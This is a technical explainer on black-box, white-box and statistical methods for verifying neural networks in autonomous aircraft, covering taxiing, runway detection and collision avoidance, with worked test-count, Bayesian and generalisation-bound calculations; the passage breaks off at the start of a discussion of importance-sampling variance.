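# Black-box and white-box statistical verification of neural networks in autonomous aircraft

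## What is being verified, and what do black-box, white-box and statistical mean?

Statistical verification of a neural network means showing, with a stated confidence or under a stated model, that its probability of failure is below a limit. In autonomous aircraft, these networks find runways in camera images, keep a taxiing aircraft on its centreline, or choose a turn that avoids another aircraft. They learn their behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot check them as they do ordinary flight software, by reading the code against the design. The alternatives are black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which use the network's architecture, weights or internal activity.

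Much of the research has used the same three systems as test cases.

### A taxiing network, a runway detector and a collision-avoidance table

Boeing built an experimental taxiing system, called TaxiNet in most of the literature, for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues describe its layout in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A forward-facing camera sits on the right wing. A network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

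*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a simple control law for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

Here $p$ is the cross-track position in metres, $\theta$ the heading error in degrees and $\phi$ the steering angle. An aircraft 5 m off the line and pointing 10 degrees further away from it gets a command of −8.1 degrees, back towards the line. If the network estimates 3 m instead of 5 m, the command shrinks to −6.6 degrees and the aircraft comes back more slowly. The camera then photographs the runway from positions the aircraft would not have reached with correct estimates. An error rate on a fixed set of photographs is therefore not enough to predict how the aircraft will behave.

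The name TaxiNet covers several different networks, so a result about one does not directly apply to another. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used a network with 24 layers and colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. The version in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reduces the image to 8 × 16 pixels and the network to three hidden layers, partly so that a proof tool can analyse it faster. A small taxiing controller is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

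The definition of failure varies just as much. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues relaxed this for runs that start up to 8 m away, requiring the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. Păsăreanu and colleagues count a failure when the aircraft is more than 8 m off the line, which puts it off the taxiway, or turned by more than 35 degrees, from which it would be hard to recover. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues at NASA and Boeing, uses the greatest distance from the line over a whole run, with a threshold in one test of 40 feet (about 12 m). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats too large an offset as the hazard and a runway excursion (leaving the runway sideways) as the accident that may follow. The choice of definition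 greatly affects the failure rate. In one batch of over 4,000 simulated runs, Fremont and colleagues found that 44.8% broke the relaxed centreline rule, while 9.1% left the runway.

The landing system comes from Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a network that takes a single camera image during the approach and predicts where the runway's four corners are in that image, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Conventional software tracks the corners from frame to frame and uses them to compute the aircraft's position and orientation. The network never operates the flight controls, and satellite or radio guidance provides a cross-check. Durand and colleagues analyse the failure "runway not detected". Misplaced corners would also be a failure,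 but a separate health monitor handles that case by checking whether the corners form a plausible shape and whether the position estimate has suddenly jumped.

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers divide the possible encounters into a grid of discrete states, work backwards in time from the collision states, and store a score for every manoeuvre in every state, rather than writing rules. The horizontal logic describes an encounter by seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The grid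 has 120 million points with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB, which is too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to reproduce the scores in a thousandth of the space. Their final design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so each network needs only the other five variables as input.

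Failure here has two levels. For the whole encounter, it is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. For the network alone, it is a wrong advisory, such as "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Either failure can occur without the other. In a simplified example of the vertical logic, Katz and colleagues point to a region where a collision is imminent but the best policy is to advise nothing, because neither climbing nor descending would help any more. A wrong advisory may also be harmless if the intruder turns away.

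### What a network computes

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of nodes, and each node multiplies the values of the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write this for layer $i$ as

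$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

where $V_i$ is the list of values in the layer, $W_i$ the table of weights and $B_i$ the list of biases. The output layer commonly leaves out the ReLU, so that scores can be negative. Training chooses the weights and biases: an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error, again and again.

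The Reluplex paper's running example is small enough to work out by hand. One input $x$ feeds two hidden nodes with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds the two. For $x = 0.5$ the hidden values are 0.5 and 0, so the output is 0.5. For $x = -2$ they are 0 and 2, so the output is 2. The network computes the absolute value of $x$. (The paper says the output is identical to the input, which is true for the range from 0 to 1 used there but not for negative numbers.) On either side of zero the network is a linear formula, and the formula changes at zero because a different node switches on. Any ReLU network is likewise linear as long as the same nodes stay on. The difficulty is the number of possible on-off patterns. Each ACAS Xu network in the Reluplex study has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, so it has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, although many of them can never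 occur.

Those networks are still tiny. With 50 nodes in each hidden layer, they have 300 weights and biases in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five and 255 in the output layer, for a total of 13,305. Julian and colleagues' version has 45 nodes per layer and about 11,000 parameters. The larger difference from the camera networks is the input. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, each with a physical meaning, while a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Image networks handle this input with convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture. The taxiing network that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied also replaces the ReLU in some layers with a curved function, the exponential linear unit, which they give as one reason they could not use off-the-shelf checking tools on it.

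### How rare a failure has to be

Aviation engineers start by listing each function of the aircraft, how it could fail and how bad each failure would be. The severity determines both a probability limit for the failure and a development assurance level, which is the rigour that the standards require of the component. Durand and colleagues reproduce the scale from ARP4754A, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems.

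| Severity of the failure | Development assurance level | Probability limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | $10^{-9}$ |
| Hazardous | B | $10^{-7}$ |
| Major | C | $10^{-5}$ |
| Minor | D | $10^{-3}$ |

Level E is for failures with no effect on safety. Katz and colleagues, in their 2025 review, put the world's jet transport at 75 million flight hours a year. At the top row's rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the entire fleet would have one such failure about every 13 years.

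Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as a major failure, level C, and limit the runway detector's failure probability to $10^{-4}$ per approach. This is ten times looser than the scale's limit for major failures, which is per hour. They call their hazard table notional, so the number is better read as an illustration than as an accepted requirement. Papers in this literature report failure probabilities per hour, per approach, per encounter or per image, and converting between them takes extra assumptions.

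The standards require traceability as well as a low failure rate. Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, every requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests of those lines, and all code must serve a requirement. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why learned weights cannot be traced this way. First, a model may have millions of parameters, and different subsets are active for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter on the output. Second, the parameters come from data, whereas the constants of a conventional yaw controller come from physics or from a requirement. Third, people cannot interpret the representations that form in the intermediate layers.

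An experiment by Julian and colleagues supports the first reason. They deleted the weights with the smallest magnitudes from a collision-avoidance network, a few at a time, and the advisories changed in scattered places rather than in one region that an engineer could assign to those weights. However, the program that multiplies the matrices is ordinary software and can go through DO-178C like any other. ACAS Xu also has a table that gives the intended answer at 120 million points, which the camera networks lack. No weight in ACAS Xu corresponds to a requirement either, but the network's overall behaviour can be compared with the table. For a task like "find the runway in this picture", the only reference is the set of images that people have labelled.

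### Conditions, frequencies and confidence

A failure probability means little unless one knows which conditions it covers and how often each occurs. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, runway type, time of day and distance. The operational distribution is how often each of these conditions is expected to occur. Durand and colleagues include both in their definition of the operational design domain, but keeping them separate makes some disagreements easier to see.

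Their own example shows why. They let the runway detector's distance from the runway range from 0 to 4 nautical miles and give it a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. About 18% of the probability then lies beyond 2 miles. Imagine a detector that always fails beyond 2 miles and never fails closer in. Its failure probability is 0.18. With all distances equally likely it would be 0.5, for the same network and the same domain. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the quantity as an average:

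$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The verifier draws conditions $\mathbf{x}$ from the distribution, runs the system to get its trajectory $f(\mathbf{x})$, scores the trajectory 1 if it violates the requirement $\psi$ and 0 if it doesn't, and takes the mean of the scores.

Testers see only a finite number of draws, so they need a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from test data by a procedure that is right at least a stated share of the time, such as 95%. The 95% describes the procedure over many repetitions, not any single bound. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the aircraft's heading into three coarse classes and counted how often the network confused them. Of 2,101 images that truly belonged to one class, the network put none into one of the other classes, so the basic version of their model gives that mistake a probability of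 zero. The true probability could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is about 0.0014, or one image in 700, and this bound holds only if the images are independent draws from the conditions of real operation. The paper states this assumption and also calculates confidence intervals for the simple estimates.

### What the verifier may see, and what the verifier claims

"White-box" and "black-box" describe a method's access to the network, which is separate from whether the method proves a property or tests for it. All four combinations exist. Writers on this subject often, and understandably, treat "white-box" as another word for proof and "black-box" as another word for testing. Corso and colleagues introduce formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, as their example of a white-box method, and they note that a black-box method would need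 a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples to rule out failure.

Reluplex uses a network's internals to prove properties of its behavior. Katz and colleagues turned the weights of the ACAS Xu networks into a system of equations and showed, for instance, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. The result covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, and therefore infinitely many inputs. The researchers acknowledge a small reservation, which is that the program used floating-point arithmetic and its safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee.

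Proof without looking at a network's internals is possible when the set of inputs is finite and small enough to test completely. Julian and colleagues ran their network at all 120 million of the table's grid points and compared its answers with the table's, which leaves no uncertainty at those points. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) turns this into a design principle. The designer finds all the stored inputs on which the network is wrong, puts the right answers for them in a small lookup table, and flies the network and the table together. The comparison establishes nothing about inputs between the grid points, however, and the method is infeasible for images, since even the reduced 8 × 16 picture, with 256 levels of grey, has about $10^{308}$ possible versions.

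The third combination, black-box access with a probability, is the most common for camera systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the taxiing network on 11,108 images and used its errors to build a table of error probabilities. In a model of the closed loop, they replaced the camera and the network with this table. A model checker, a standard tool of formal verification, then calculated the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. Verification described as "formal" therefore does not necessarily examine the network's internals. *SAVER* (2024) also works from samples. It adds random noise to the taxiing camera's pixels and tests whether the aircraft gets within 1 m of the centreline with at least 90% probability.

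The second half of the same Păsăreanu study combines white-box and statistical methods. The researchers extracted rules from the network and used them as a guard during operation, so that the system discards an image that fails the check and takes another. They say the guard needs white-box access. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed, and the team recalculated the error probabilities from those alone. The result is still a probability under a distribution, but obtaining it now requires information from inside the network.

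Falsification, the search for any input that makes the system fail, falls outside this scheme. A single counterexample disproves a claim of perfect safety. A search that finds none does not prove the claim, and it gives a failure rate only if the search has a probability model. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, also distinguish claims about the network alone from claims about the closed loop. In the closed loop, the property concerns the state of the aircraft, and the calculation includes the equations of motion.

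Durand and colleagues argue for staying outside the network because Reluplex and similar tools need to know the architecture or the activations and therefore do not scale to real aircraft models. This inference looks doubtful once access and claim are kept apart. These tools need so much computation because they cover every input in a continuous set. A method that reads the weights or activations for a more modest purpose can avoid that computation, as the run-time guard on a 24-layer network shows. The size limit on proofs is also somewhat less strict than Durand and colleagues suggest. Tran and colleagues cite the use of reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs, on image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. Durand and colleagues argue more convincingly that architectures change quickly and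 every applicant customises them, so a certification method tied to one design would soon be out of date.

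## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

The simplest black-box method is to run the system repeatedly, under conditions drawn from the operational distribution, and count the failures. It works the same way for a network of any size or architecture, but it takes many runs to show that failures are rare.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failure. If the failure probability is $p$, each test succeeds with probability $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The tester rules out every $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value left is the 95% confidence bound:

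$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. The earlier bound of 0.0014 for 2,101 taxiing images comes from this formula. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, which requires only about 50% more tests, but making the upper bound on $p$ ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

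If $k$ failures occur, the tester looks for the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Failures seen | 95% bound, roughly | Tests needed to show $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 30,000 |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 47,400 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 63,000 |
| 10 | $17.0/n$ | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Extending the campaign from 30,000 to 47,400 tests after seeing one failure gives a system that fails at exactly $10^{-4}$ two chances to pass, and raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. A plan that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A detector with a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. Allowing one failure in 47,400 tests lowers its chance of rejection to 8%.

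Some valid bounds need far more data than the binomial formula. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose regulating AI the way aviation is regulated, with an authority setting an acceptable failure probability and a statistical tool computing an upper bound on the real one without examining the network's internals. One step of their procedure uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. To keep that error below $10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence, it needs about 150 million samples. The binomial formula needs far fewer because it takes into account that counts of rare events vary little.

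The runway detector in Durand and colleagues' example would need 29,960 approaches without a miss to show that it meets the limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach, slightly fewer than the 30,000 given by the $3/n$ approximation. They report that Xwing's cargo airline makes more than 400 flights a week with 35 Cessna Caravans. At one approach per flight, the fleet would need about 75 weeks. That is feasible if nobody retrains the network in the meantime, because a network with new weights is a new system and the count would have to start again.

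Showing that a system meets the limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour takes 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 342,000 years. Katz and colleagues report that the world's jet transports fly 75 million hours a year, so together they would need 40 years. Importance sampling can reduce the number of hours needed, but it requires a probability model of the operating conditions.

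### Why camera frames are not separate tests

The formula requires that the result of one test does not change the probability of failure in another. Frames from a video do not meet this requirement because two images taken a moment apart on the same approach show the same runway in the same light, through the same haze and lens. If the network misses the runway in the first, it will probably miss it in the second.

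Durand and colleagues' certification set, which the developers never see, contains 3,488 real images from nine flights. If every image were an independent test and the detector got them all right, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about $8.6 \times 10^{-4}$. If only the flights are independent, there are nine tests, and the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/9}$, or about 0.28. Durand and colleagues calculate neither bound and instead estimate the failure probability from simulated approaches.

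If a detector misses the runway in every image taken when the sun is low behind the runway, and this happens on one approach in ten, the chance that nine flights include no such approach is $0.9^9$, or 39%. The detector would then be right on all 3,488 images, and a tester who treated the images as independent would report a failure probability below 0.09%, even though the detector fails on 10% of approaches.

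The truth usually lies between the two extremes, because images from one flight also differ in distance and angle. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per flight, about 388 for Xwing, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same flight. With $\rho = 0.01$, the 3,488 images are equivalent to about 717 independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, they are equivalent to 88, and the bound for a test with no failures is about 0.03. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures. A bigger problem is that a test with no failures gives no information about how failures cluster, so the tester has to get $\rho$ from somewhere else. Counting flights instead of images avoids having to guess $\rho$ and matches the requirement, which is per approach.

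Xwing separates its data by flight so that the network can't score well by remembering a landing it has seen. Its policy doesn't allow images from one landing sequence to appear in both the training set and the certification set. This makes the certification set independent of the training set, but the images within the certification set still depend on one another.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, an earlier Xwing paper by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), calls for data from separate flights at minimum, preferably collected by an independent party. The team also labels each image with its place in the video sequence, which a tester needs to count by flight. Their own test of a system that detects other aircraft used 379 images in four distance bands. Requirements for particular conditions, such as a maximum miss rate at close range, increase the number of tests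 needed, because each band needs its own. If the bands were equal in size, each would have about 95 images, and even 95 independent images without a miss would give an upper bound of only about 3% on the miss rate.

### The 1993 argument against testing for one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about critical software. The first came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with the objection that software does not wear out, so it is either correct or incorrect and has no failure rate. Their answer is that the inputs arrive at random, and therefore so do the errors. If each input causes a failure with probability $p$ and the program handles $K$ inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within $t$ hours is

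$$P_{\text{sys}}(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}$$

A failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. At ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input, $p$, must be below $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. The first failure would therefore take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

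Butler and Finelli then examine two ways around the problem. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extend this trend and find that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the bugs that cause the most failures appear first, so each later one takes longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

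The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, the combined system fails with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would allow. For very reliable systems, testing cannot confirm independence either, since versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely show no joint failure in a century of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, accept that separate versions bring some gain over a single one, but this does not justify multiplying the failure probabilities.

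Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who starts with no information and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t + t_0}$$

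After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run another 1,000 hours without one. For a 95% chance, that period drops to 53 hours. An assessor who wants an even chance of $10^6$ failure-free hours but will test for only $10^3$ must, in effect, believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

That belief might come from the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product of the same process as a trial. If all $n$ products met their targets, an assessor who began with no information should expect the next to do so with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes in ten trials give a probability of 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. This calculation assumes that the products are alike, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.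 They also doubt that proofs can supply the missing confidence, because a proof may contain an error and applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings.

This does not make the requirement unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. A manufacturer may well build a system this reliable, but the argument is that nobody can demonstrate that reliability by testing before the system enters service.

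### Faster tests, prior evidence and easier requirements

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate can be demonstrated, although readers of the 1993 papers often inferred one, such as $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can afford to collect, and computers have become much cheaper. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand machines would complete 3 billion flight hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini caution that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure is correct. A simulator that omits a hazard met once in a million hours could run for 3 billion hours without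 revealing the failures that hazard would cause.

The second reply is to use evidence from before the test, but cautiously. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor does not have to describe a whole range of beliefs about the failure probability. One statement is enough, for instance a confidence $\theta$ that the system never fails at all. The calculation then assumes the worst distribution that agrees with this statement. All the remaining belief sits just above the limit $p^*$, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

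$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the system is perfect ($\theta = 0.9$), showing a limit of $10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence takes about 7,470 approaches instead of 29,960. With $\theta = 0.5$ it takes 29,440, which is almost no saving. The method makes moderate requirements easier to verify, but extreme ones remain impractical. Even with $\theta = 0.9$, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour still requires 750 million hours, or ten years of the world's jet traffic.

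The value of $\theta$ also needs justification. By the formula for earlier products, 90% corresponds to eight similar products that all turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that good development practice and proofs support confidence that a product has no faults, because that is their aim, but don't support a particular failure rate above zero. This suits a small network such as ACAS Xu, where a proof can exclude certain wrong advisories. Nobody expects a runway detector to be perfect on every image, so its assessor would need a weaker claim. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most $10^{-5}$, the test takes about 8,300 approaches. That confidence is harder to defend, because it concerns a specific low failure rate, which the test is supposed to establish.

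A third reply is to change the requirement. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise engineers to design systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Xwing's landing system follows this approach. Its notional hazard table limits the probability of losing the aircraft's heading to $10^{-9}$ per approach, but the runway detector only has to meet $10^{-4}$ because satellite and radio guidance back it up. The detector therefore needs 100,000 times fewer tests than it would if it had to meet $10^{-9}$ itself.

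The saving depends on whether the parts fail independently. If the detector misses one runway in 10,000 and the backup guidance fails on one approach in 100,000, the chance that both fail on the same approach is $10^{-9}$ only if the two failures are independent. Independence is more plausible here than for three programs written from one specification, since fog blocks a camera's view but doesn't affect a radio receiver. A fault in a shared computer or power supply could still disable both.

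Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby, whose work the 2011 article cites, found a way to weaken the assumption. They pair an ordinary channel, whose failure probability has been measured, with a second channel simple enough that it may have no faults. Any fault in the second channel is there before the first flight, so a difficult image cannot make a fault more likely. The probability that both channels fail is then at most the failure probability of the first multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. If a detector fails with probability $10^{-4}$ and its monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most $10^{-6}$. A monitor that checks the wrong thing is imperfect even if its code is flawless.

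### Bounds from the network's complexity

All these calculations rely on test data that was not used to build the network. Machine-learning theorists have also tried to bound the failure probability from the training data, using white-box information about how complex the network is. They call these bounds generalisation bounds, because a network generalises when it does as well on new data as on its training examples.

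The idea is easiest to see in a mistake that testers can make. Suppose a team tries 20 networks on the same test set, and each of them has a failure probability exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn for this reason that repeated evaluations on a test set need careful control. The remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the candidates. For $H$ candidates, the bound for one that makes no errors becomes

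$$p \le \frac{\ln H + \ln 20}{n}$$

With 20 candidates this is $6/n$, twice the bound for one.

Training is the same kind of selection on a much larger scale, since the algorithm may pick any combination of weights. The 13,305 weights and biases of one ACAS Xu network, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow $2^{425{,}760}$ different networks, so $\ln H$ is about 295,000. If the network makes no errors on 2.7 million independent training examples, which is about one network's share of the ACAS Xu table, the bound on its error probability is 0.11. No errors on the same number of independent test examples, kept out of training, would give a bound of about $10^{-6}$. For a camera network with two million weights, $\ln H$ is about 44 million. Dividing by Xwing's 23,442 real training images gives a bound of about 1,900, which theorists call vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

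Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory counts more carefully. Many settings of the weights give the same answers on a given set of examples, so it counts the different patterns of answers. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of examples to which networks of a given design can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible way. A standard bound for a network without training errors is

$$p \le \frac{2}{n}\left(d \log_2 \frac{2en}{d} + \log_2 40\right)$$

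For ReLU networks, $d$ grows at least as fast as the number of weights. If $d$ is 13,305, the 2.7 million examples give a bound of 0.10, which is hardly better than the bound from the crude count.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measure how much the network learned from the data. The analyst chooses a probability distribution $P$ over networks before seeing the data. Training leads to another distribution, $Q$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved away from $P$. If the networks in $Q$ make no training errors, their average failure probability satisfies

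$$p \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/0.05)}{n}$$

With 23,442 independent images and a divergence of 1,000, the bound is 0.043. Even if training had not moved the distribution at all, the bound would be $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$, which is above Xwing's limit. *Generalization bounds* (2020) presents a PAC-Bayes bound on the function a network computes, which does significantly better than bounds on its parameters. Roughly, the PAC-Bayes bound depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data.

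The bound from a held-out test has no complexity term, so it does not depend on the network's size. Both this bound and a generalisation bound require independent examples drawn from the conditions of operation, so a generalisation bound does not solve the problem of correlated frames. However, a generalisation bound needs no held-out data, and it may show before a test whether a design has enough training examples for its size.

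The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the idea with Daedalean, a Zurich company developing flight control software, in a project that ended in 2020. In a presentation of the results, EASA called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance, its term for development assurance adapted to trained systems. Cima and colleagues, reporting on the follow-up project, add that the guarantee holds only if the inputs in flight come from the distribution identified during development.

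EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, written for the agency by Airbus Protect and two partners and published in May 2024, later applied the bounds to aviation systems, including a transcriber of air traffic control speech, a detector of aircraft damage and ACAS Xu. For moderately sized networks, the bounds on the gap between performance on training data and on new data were precise enough to add confidence in the test results. For deep networks, they were inconclusive. The team also found that networks with better scores on some measures based on the size of the weights generalise worse. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests and simulation.

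Held-out tests also have the practical advantage that engineers can run them on the version of the network that flies. Engineers convert a trained network before installing it on an aircraft computer, often by rounding its weights, and Cima and colleagues stress that performance guarantees must still hold afterward. A bound from the training data applies to the network before conversion, whereas Durand and colleagues compute their certification results on the converted network.

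## How can failure probability be estimated from about a thousand simulations?

With a simulator, the tester can choose the conditions of every run. For example, steep approaches can make up half of the tests even though pilots rarely fly them, as long as the tester corrects the result for how rare they are. The tester can also fit a surrogate model, a fast-running statistical approximation of the system, to the completed runs and use it to predict the results of the others. Both methods reduce the number of runs needed, but each adds an assumption that plain testing does not require.

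### Why random sampling is expensive

Plain random sampling estimates the failure probability $P$ by the share of failures in $n$ runs drawn from the operational distribution. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of $P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

For $P = 10^{-4}$ and a relative error of 10%, $n$ is about a million runs, of which about 100 fail. At one second per image, the runs take 12 days. If each run is a one-minute taxi with the network in the closed loop, they take almost two years. With only 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. For a near mid-air collision with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per encounter, Katz and colleagues say that billions of simulated encounters are needed. A relative error of 10% would take 100 billion.

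### Importance sampling

Let $I(\mathbf{x})$ be 1 if the system fails under conditions $\mathbf{x}$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the operational distribution. The tester picks another distribution $q(\mathbf{x})$, the proposal, that produces dangerous conditions more often. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P = \int I(\mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} = \int I(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

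The tester draws the $\mathbf{x}_i$ from the proposal $q$ and counts each failure with the weight $p/q$ instead of 1. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ can produce every possible failure.

Suppose a runway detector fails whenever the glide slope, the angle at which the aircraft descends towards the runway, is steeper than 5 degrees. In operation the angle follows a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. The failure probability is then $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 3.2 million runs if the tester samples angles from that curve. If the tester instead samples uniformly between 1 and 7 degrees, a third of the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by how likely its angle is in operation relative to the test, so a failure at 5.1 degrees counts as 0.0007 of a failure. This method reaches the same accuracy in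 2,500 runs. Sampling from a bell curve of the same width centred on 5 degrees reduces this to about 450.

The variance of the estimate shows how far this can go:

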